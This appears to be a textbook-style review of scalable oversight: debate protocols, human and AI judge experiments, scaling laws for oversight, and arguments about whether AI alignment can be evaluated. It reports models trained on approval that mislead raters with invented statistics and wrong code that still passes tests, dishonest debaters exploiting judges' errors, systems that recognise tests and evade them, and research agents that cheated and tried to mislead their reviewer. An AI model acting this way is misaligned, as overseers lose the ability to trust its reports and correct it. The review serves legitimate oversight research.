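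An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is small. Suppose a drug works if most of 99 published studies say so and are sound, and 66 of them qualify. At least 17 of the answers about those 66 studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 qualify, one wrong answer is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. The first preprint defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. The three researchers who found and corrected the error became co-authors of the 2026 version.

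When an argument isn't stable, an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim, but an honest prover may fail to win with a true one. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting good answers. An overseer can often tolerate this, but how much is lost depends on how many true answers have only unstable arguments to support them.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The challenger can either pick a subclaim to pursue or object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses if that objection is right. If the proposer relies on 66 of 99 papers and the claim is false, a paper chosen at random from the 66 has at least a one in four chance of being bad. Suppose each paper's soundness depends in the same way on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. The bottom level then has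 970,299 statements. A single debate has at least a one in $4^3 = 64$ chance of ending at a false one, so about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, give a 95% chance of catching the false claim.

This protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas the prover-estimator version guarantees this only on average over many questions. Li and his co-authors also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

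The new protocol saves no work on an argument in which every step must hold. If each claim splits into two that must both be true, $\rho$ is 2, and over 20 levels the work grows to $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, which is also the number of statements at the bottom. A formal proof is such an argument, but a proof checker can read all of it. Debate helps most where evidence is plentiful and no single piece is decisive, as in medicine or social science. If the final judgements are sound, premise 2 (that people cannot evaluate solutions to problems beyond human cognition) is false for some of those questions too.

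### When the judge gets the last question wrong

All these results assume that a person can correctly judge the final question, which is sometimes reasonable. In an example from Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, a debate about a large change to a program ends with the question of which version of a library is running, which anyone with access can look up. But a dishonest debater can also use the debate to look for questions that people get wrong.

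Suppose the judge of the prime-counting debate is right about every number except 1,001, which she thinks is prime (it is 7 × 11 × 13). A dishonest proposer can claim 82,026 primes, one too many, by counting 1,001. The challenger follows the error through all 20 splits and correctly says that 1,001 isn't prime, but the judge rules against the challenger. The proposer can win this way every time, even though the judge is wrong about only one statement in a million.

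Adding more judges corrects random mistakes, but it won't help if they all think 1,001 is prime. But the challenger could show them the factors if the rules let the debate continue. The methods could therefore work under a weaker assumption, that every mistake a judge makes has a correction she would accept.

People don't always accept corrections. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggest choosing better judges, training them, or at least finding out which questions people can't judge. Researchers have since tested debate with real judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient protocol allows for random variation in human answers, but they left open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions, which are the hard-to-supervise tasks where an overseer most needs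 help.

### Which limits debate can overcome

Decomposition and debate are best suited to problems that are too long for one person. They can also help with interactions between many factors. In statistics, each interaction is a difference between two simpler ones, so a debate can narrow a five-way interaction to a single one of its 32 crop yields in five steps. Few interactions outside statistics can be split this neatly.

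When knowledge is spread among many people, different people can judge different final questions, so a machinist can answer a question about her own lathe. But the debaters can't cite what she has never told anyone, and they may not know to ask her. Debate also doesn't help with the halting problem or with late feedback. The claim that a flood barrier will hold for a century may split into claims about steel, waves and maintenance, but some of these are still about the future, and the judge can only say whether they sound plausible.

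Concepts the judge lacks are the hardest obstacle, because they can remain in the final question. Sometimes this doesn't matter, as in an example Irving and his co-authors give from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Suppose both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A person who has never heard of any of these can still see that the free functor must be unique, because she only has to check that the conclusion follows from the premises, as a proof checker does.

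Most expertise is hard to break into steps that a judge can check. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate can examine, from knowledge that comes from learning patterns in data. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident about many more questions than they could explain to a layperson one checkable step at a time. An experienced nurse may recognise that a patient is about to get worse from a pattern she has seen hundreds of times. If she had to describe it in separate statements about skin colour and breathing, each would be weak evidence, and the pattern that convinced her might be lost. AI systems learn largely from patterns in data, so much of their knowledge may be like the nurse's. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, which generally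 assumes that a debate with a fixed number of turns can define the right answer.

A debater could try to teach the judge the missing concept. A worker with 15 minutes can't learn a concept that takes a month, but a judge with more time might. She would then have to decide whether the concept is sound, with only the two debaters to guide her. Irving and his co-authors compare the missing concept to probability, which a judge may have to understand before she can combine evidence correctly. Someone who didn't understand probability could check all the arithmetic in a drug trial and still not see why 60 recoveries out of 100 might be luck.

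## Experiments on how well people and weaker models judge stronger ones

Someone who doesn't understand probability might judge a drug trial better after hearing two AI systems argue about it, or she might only become more certain of a wrong answer. To find out, researchers need questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge can't. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching, in which an AI model knows more about a task than the participants but less than a panel of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the result at the end.

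Bowman and colleagues take an example from Cotra in which people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed a lot of medical research and a lot of nonsense. If doctors find the advice wrong, the participants know their method failed and can try another. The hope is to find methods reliable enough that people can stop asking the experts and use the same methods on problems that have no experts.

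### What people add to a model's answers

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, in which participants could only chat with a model. They used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. One consisted of exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other had questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for people to read the story.

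| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, although the model often made mistakes. Each test had only four participants, after the researchers dropped one from each group for doing better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which an overseer of a real system wouldn't. Even among answers where the four were collectively as confident as the scale allowed, 19% were wrong on the exam questions and 12% on the story questions.

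A score like this can also come from someone who never evaluates the model at all. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, so that she scores 55% alone. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on everything else, she scores

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 76\%.$$

She beats the model by 16 percentage points without judging any of its answers, but her advantage disappears once the model knows everything she knows.

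Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from 2022 and found signs that people had done something like this. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This doesn't prove that the conversations were useless, since participants may have talked longer about harder questions, but it makes the original result less encouraging.

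Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on subjects the participants knew little about. They asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions, and the model's answer was right on exactly three. People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% if they had always accepted its answers.

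Half of the participants had first read the model's best arguments for both options. This made no clear difference overall, but these participants were right more often when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer's judgment matters most. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Many participants who caught an error did so by getting the model to contradict itself, and a more capable model might not do so.

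More time and internet access didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. After the research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what you already believe. Someone who confirms one true detail in a wrong answer may trust the rest of it more.

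The freelancers finished with 74% right, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but it might help an overseer to form her own view before reading the system's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and AI worked together less well when the AI answered first.

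### What training on approval does to the judge

Wrong answers can also become more convincing because developers train a model on people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with small language models that answered questions about long texts or wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers used reward models that had learned from human judgements. They had too few ratings for the programs, so they watched how people checked code. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

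They then asked 45 people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often after it. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
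|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot users' general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

After the models were trained with the first kind of reward, the judges' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The models had become better at inventing statistics and at defending a wrong answer without contradicting themselves. Their programs had become harder to read, so people relied on tests, and the wrong programs often passed every test that people wrote. One program that fooled its judge passed only 27% of the official tests, while the model's attempt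 at the same task before training passed 58%, but its errors were much easier to catch.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, the models improved, and their remaining errors misled people much less. This supports the idea that the damage came from the raters' blind spots and not from training itself. The models were very small by today's standards and the judges had only minutes, so the exact percentages probably wouldn't hold for an expert with a day to spend.

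The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead people by accident. This result challenges the hope that people can judge systems by their internal workings when their answers are too hard to judge.

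### Debates in front of human judges

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point out an invented statistic. The theorems about debate assume that the judge gets the last question right, and experiments can test how well real judges do. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenter assigns, which is right in half of the cases. The judge can often question the adviser but never hears from an opponent.

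Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about stories. Michael and colleagues got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where human debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which they heard from only one adviser. Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 48%. Judges did better as the debaters became more persuasive, but in consultancies they did worse as the adviser got stronger.

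In these successful experiments, the judges lacked a text that would have settled the question, but the debaters could show them quotations from it that the judges knew to be genuine. Such a quotation works a little like a certificate, because the judge can rely on it without trusting the debater who chose it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with AI judges on many kinds of task. When the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. A debate about whether a ten-year plan will work is closer to that case, since there is no hidden text to quote.

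In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without hiding a text from the judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and analysed the judgements of 507 people. One pair was about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Each person chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the basic version, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

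Of the 92 people in this version, 38 (41%) were right before the debate and 53 (58%) afterwards, a statistically significant improvement ($p = 0.028$). Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong one. If the debates had merely confused people into guessing, accuracy would also have risen, since 41% is below the 50% expected by chance, but right and wrong answers would have changed at about the same rate.

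Consultancy had no such effect. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than the rise from 58 to 68 among those who read a debate. An overseer who judged the two methods by her own confidence would therefore have preferred consultancy.

Carro and colleagues were especially interested in people who started with a mistaken belief about the whole topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The basic version had 45 such people, and the number who chose the right statement rose from 9 to 20 after the debate. This group is too small for the result to be statistically significant on its own, and more than half were still wrong afterwards. The difference between the final scores, 58% for debate and 49% for consultancy,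 could also be due to chance. There is therefore better evidence that debate moves people in the right direction than that it makes them good judges.

Combining several judges helped more. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and gave more weight to the votes of the more confident. The groups' accuracy was 46% before the debates and 65% after them. Letting people discuss a debate with each other didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. People who put their confidence at 85 or more after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone who read a debate on the question they were judging. An overseer could accept only these confident verdicts, but she would have to investigate the rest, which made up about 72% of the total.

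### When the judge is also an AI

People are too slow to judge millions of debates, so developers would like weaker AI models to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The better models' training data probably already included the facts, so the debates could add little. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it.

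Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of copies of one model, judges tended to give in to the majority during discussion, and lone correct judges gave in more often than lone incorrect ones. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, where it rose from 58% to 64%. Developers who want a second opinion from AI should therefore not ask another copy of the same model.

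Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that weak judges may do better when the AI models advising them cooperate instead of debating. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and one was right. In their method, each adviser looks for the exact point behind the disagreement and may change its answer, whereas in a debate it has to defend its first answer throughout. Averaged over 12 combinations of test, advisers and judge, two weak AI judges were right 62% of the time with this method and 49% with debate. Debate also did worse than giving these judges separate arguments with no exchange between the advisers, which scored 57%. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate than with cooperation.

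However, the judge contributes almost nothing to the cooperative method. The advisers ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Someone who knew which adviser was generally better could have scored about 65% by using its first answers. The method also assumes that both advisers are honestly looking for the truth, and it gives up the safeguard of debate, in which each side gains from the other's loss. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a false consensus could lead people to rely too much on the AI. The method is a promising way for honest models to correct each other, but the judge still needs some other reason to think the models are honest.

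### How oversight changes with the capability gap

All these experiments use a few particular judges and models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the capability gap, the difference in ability between the overseer and the system overseen, gets wider. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or its opponent wins, and give each a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

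$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

If the two sides have equal ratings, each wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of games.

Engels and colleagues rate a model's general ability separately from its skill at a particular oversight game, because the two can differ. They take the general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. A gap of 400 points on that scale means users prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. In the researchers' model, skill at a game stays flat until a system is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. If each extra point of general ability adds half a point of skill for both sides, and the two would be evenly matched at equal general ability, an overseer 400 points weaker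 in general ability is 200 points weaker at the game and wins about 24% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games against each other:

- In Debate, a judge has to pick the true answer after hearing two debaters.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program.
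- In Wargames, one model role-plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another tries to stop it, and a third decides what happens.

They used the results to calculate how well a chain of overseers would do. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Suppose skill rises point for point with general ability, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally able, and the final system is 800 points more able than the first overseer. If the first overseer checks the final system directly, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If the chain has four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. All four must win, so the chain succeeds with probability $0.76^4$, or about 33%. With eight steps this falls to 27%, because there are more chances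 to fail. If the overseer has no advantage when both sides are equally able, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the researchers predict that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. All the predictions get worse for wider gaps.

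These numbers are forecasts from straight lines fitted to the games' results, and nobody has observed such a chain at work. They also assume that one step's failure doesn't affect the others. The games themselves were fairly simple, and people could often spot the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code easily. Engels and colleagues were encouraged that more able models made better judges in Debate but not more successful debaters. Recchia and colleagues reply that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the more able judges may have known more of the answers themselves. The model's percentages are less useful than its guidance to measure how much of an advantage the overseer starts with and which side gains more from extra ability.

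### Answers that somebody already knew

Every question in these experiments had an answer that some person already knew. The researchers made the questions hard for the judges by hiding a text, limiting their time or choosing people from outside the field. A layperson who has never heard of the American ban on supersonic flights can understand it from a one-sentence explanation. Debate could work much less well on problems beyond human cognition, where the judge may lack a concept that takes years to learn or the argument may be too long for anyone to follow.

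Easy facts also help the honest debater. A model defending the truth about supersonic flight can mention Concorde, so its success is little evidence that debate can handle obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can find. The researchers could tell that consultancy had raised confidence but not accuracy only because they could score the answers. If a method stopped working on a problem that nobody had solved, its users might not notice.

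Researchers can get ground truth without a human expert in two ways. One is Leike's method of planting a flaw in a real answer, though planted flaws may differ from the ones that training produces, as they did for the detection method that Wen and colleagues tried. The other is to use theorems that AI systems have proved and a proof checker has verified. Researchers could show people a debate about whether such a theorem is true, without telling them the checker's result, and the question could be one that no person had been able to answer. This would test human judgement much harder than any experiment so far, but it would cover only crisp tasks, not questions such as whether an economic plan is wise or a proposal for making AI safe will work.

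## Whether aligning advanced AI is itself beyond human evaluation

A government that wrongly approves an economic plan can usually abandon it later. If people wrongly approve a plan for making a very capable AI system safe, the system might stop them from correcting the mistake. Some researchers therefore think that alignment is itself a problem whose solutions people can't evaluate. Their argument has four premises:

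1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced AI system is safe.
2. People therefore have to measure other things and judge what these imply about safety, which is a fuzzy task (one without clear criteria of success).
3. Human judgement on this task is systematically wrong.
4. People can't learn from their mistakes, because a single one could be a catastrophe.

If all four are true, people can't reliably tell a safe system from a dangerous one before they put it to use.

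### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the strongest version of this argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task people can.) He accepts that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, which do little harm when they fail. But he argues that at some point they will run a system that could kill everyone, and if it fails, nobody will be left to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on this first critical try.

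He also defends the other premises. Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalizing it afterwards, so whatever it learns about safety must carry over from harmless situations to dangerous ones. Human approval is an unreliable measure of safety, because a system can also earn it by exploiting raters' predictable errors, deceiving the raters or replacing them.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could check a plan from such a system. He thinks the plan that matters most is one drastic enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. He argues that it would depend on facts people don't know, so they couldn't work out its consequences. He compares them to someone from the thirteenth century who sees the correct design for an air conditioner and still can't tell why cold air would come out.

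That person could find out whether the machine worked by switching it on, even if he never understood it. The test is safe because a broken air conditioner does little harm, but nobody can safely test a plan that might kill everyone. So premise 4 must also be true for people's ignorance of how a plan works to make the plan impossible to check.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment is beyond human cognition. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds) in six months. He also thinks people could find these ideas themselves, given a hundred years and unlimited attempts. In his view, they lack a safe way to find out which ideas work. An AI system might one day write such a textbook, but its readers would have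 to tell it from a convincing fake. Readers of the textbook from the future wouldn't have this problem, because they would know that its methods had worked.

### How well the premises hold up

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a more detailed case. They assume that no AI system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective, and argue that honest mistakes alone could cause a disaster. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on how to align their successors. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates from all the evidence how likely the next system is to be safe.

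Premise 1 is true of the worst risks. Developers can't give a system the means to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They can instead test its honesty in the laboratory, study small models deliberately trained to misbehave, or look for warning signs in its internal activity. The premise is less true of everyday faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which users encountered in ordinary use.

Premise 2 follows fairly easily. Someone has to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much larger one, and reasonable experts may disagree. Even work that seems routine involves such decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. Improvements in a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate, since researchers can usually measure them with a benchmark (a standard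 set of test tasks).

Premise 3 has the least support. Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole scientific fields have held on to mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led them to give up the idea. This shows that experts can share an error for decades, but not how often they are wrong about safety. The argument also depends on experts erring mostly by calling dangerous systems safe. If they mostly called safe systems dangerous, people would lose some useful systems but wouldn't be in danger. A developer that wants to release its product has an obvious reason to err towards approval, so the premise is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the bias.

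Premise 4 depends on how capable the system is. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models' intentions often appear in their written reasoning. Researchers can therefore still learn by trial and error. They would lose this option once a system could prevent people from correcting it, and nobody knows when that will be. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only after systems start to deceive their developers, which would leave little time to study them safely.

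### Why reviewers may miss errors in AI-made research

People make mistakes in safety research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find an AI system's mistakes harder to spot:

1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
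3. Copies of a model have the same training and internal settings, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents can produce more research than anyone has time to review carefully.
5. Safety arguments for a superintelligence may use concepts or rules of thumb that people can't follow.

Only the fifth reason clearly involves a limit of human cognition, and it is a prediction about future systems. The other four would be a problem even for reviewers who could understand every line given enough time, so better procedures might help. For instance, once someone notices the problem with the file name, a program can search every test for similar hints. But models can also identify a text's author from very subtle clues, and a reviewer who doesn't know about these clues won't look for them.

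Mistakes may also spread between agents. Human researchers currently design most of the measures that agents try to do well on. If an agent designs a flawed measure and a hundred other agents use it, all their results will share the flaw, however carefully each one worked.

### Ten results that may count as one

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose an overseer starts out thinking that a new system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. She has ten tests. A safe system always passes each of them, and a dangerous one passes half the time, so each pass favours safety by two to one. If the tests are independent, the probability that a system is dangerous after passing $k$ of them is

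$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \frac{1}{1+2^{k}}.$$

One pass brings it down from 50% to 33%, and ten bring it down to about 0.1%.

If all ten tests instead depend on one assumption, so that a dangerous system that passes one passes them all, the ten passes provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability of danger is still 33%. The overseer has the same ten correct reports in both cases, but the risk is more than 300 times as high in the second.

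In practice she would probably be unsure whether the tests share a weakness. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are independent and a 10% chance that a dangerous system can recognise all of them and behave well until they are over. A dangerous system then passes all ten with probability

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{2^{10}} + 0.1 \approx 0.101,$$

and the probability that a system that has passed is dangerous is $0.101/1.101$, or about 9%. A thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly change this figure, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the tests don't work. She would learn much more from one test that a system couldn't recognise.

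Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, without the numbers, of ten papers that all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. They trace such connections between papers to the agents, the human reviewers and the research methods. Some are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model. Others don't show up when a reviewer compares papers two at a time. Similarly, if someone tosses two coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed models couldn't do this would fail at once.

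Engineers sometimes use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which findings depend on which assumptions, and a computer can then combine the probabilities. But somebody has to think of the shared assumption first. An AI system could also pick out a few key papers for people to read, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system write a few new papers that summarise a large body of research, and scoring them by how well a second system can use them to predict the original conclusions. They think existing forms of debate and similar methods don't yet deal well with connected evidence.

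### Small steps between generations

Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith are more hopeful, because nobody has to get from today's models to a superintelligence in one step. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan, drawing on work by both, in which people first make sure that an initial system isn't scheming. That system helps them assess a slightly more capable one, which then helps with the next. If the steps are small enough, each system should be able to do the research needed for the next step.

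The first systems could help without solving alignment. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that they could run a huge number of experiments to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI, including methods for detecting scheming. For example, researchers could plant flaws in models and see which methods detect them. This would help with premise 3, because researchers could measure the errors in their judgement and correct some of them before they had to judge a more dangerous system.

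Errors can add up over many steps, as they do in the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues modelled. Even if each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, ten in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time. A small increase in ability may also change a system's behaviour a lot, for example if it becomes just capable enough to deceive its testers. The post *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* responds to the claim that each generation can help control the next indefinitely. It predicts that developers can easily shape AI systems with rewards up to some level of capability, but that beyond it only a superhuman system could design and oversee another. Supporters of small steps can accept this, since they plan to use AI overseers, but people would then have to trust an overseer whose safety they could no longer judge directly.

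### What AI agents have done for alignment

AI agents can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to requests designed to get around safeguards. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and shared the results.

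The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault, but not the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. They measured how much each method closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score, so an improvement from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). They also improved scores for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

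The agents did better than people on the seven faults that had human ideas for comparison. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas and had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for a fault. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for people. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. But giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference, which suggests that they didn't need one for this kind of work.

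Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The most successful method used only about 2,400 training examples.

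An earlier experiment addressed a problem closer to oversight itself. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their results were scored on a scale where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor and 1 meant it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

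In all these experiments, people had already decided what to measure. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can speed up research on known faults, but they don't show that a better score makes a system safe. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. This is the problem premise 2 describes, and the researchers could see it only because they had other benchmarks to check against. They acknowledge that some faults have no benchmark yet and that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise.

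A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight attempts they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the agents themselves wouldn't have recognised.

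### Choosing between safety proposals

AI models are much worse at judging research than at improving a score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the test kept only pairs about which they reported strong confidence. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would match the researchers' choices only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

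One reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the human experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used little computing and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time and resources. Another limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A model would therefore lose points for disagreeing with the experts even when its judgement was better, and gain points for copying their biases. Researchers could avoid this by using proposals that somebody has since carried out, but the results would show only whether each project succeeded, not whether it was the best use of the time.

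### Claims that safe AI is impossible

Several writers go further than Bowkis and Yudkowsky and argue that mathematics or logic rules out any guarantee of safety. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. A programmer could then take any program $T$ and write a new one that runs $T$ and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if $T$ stops, so the checker would reveal whether $T$ stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so no such checker exists.

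The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that must give the right answer about every possible program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid the problem. An overseer can then reject any program the checker doesn't approve, as in Christiano's "try again" example, and lose only some safe programs. Programmers can also write code that is easier to check. For example, a program whose only loops repeat a fixed number of times always stops, and a checker can confirm this by looking at the loops.

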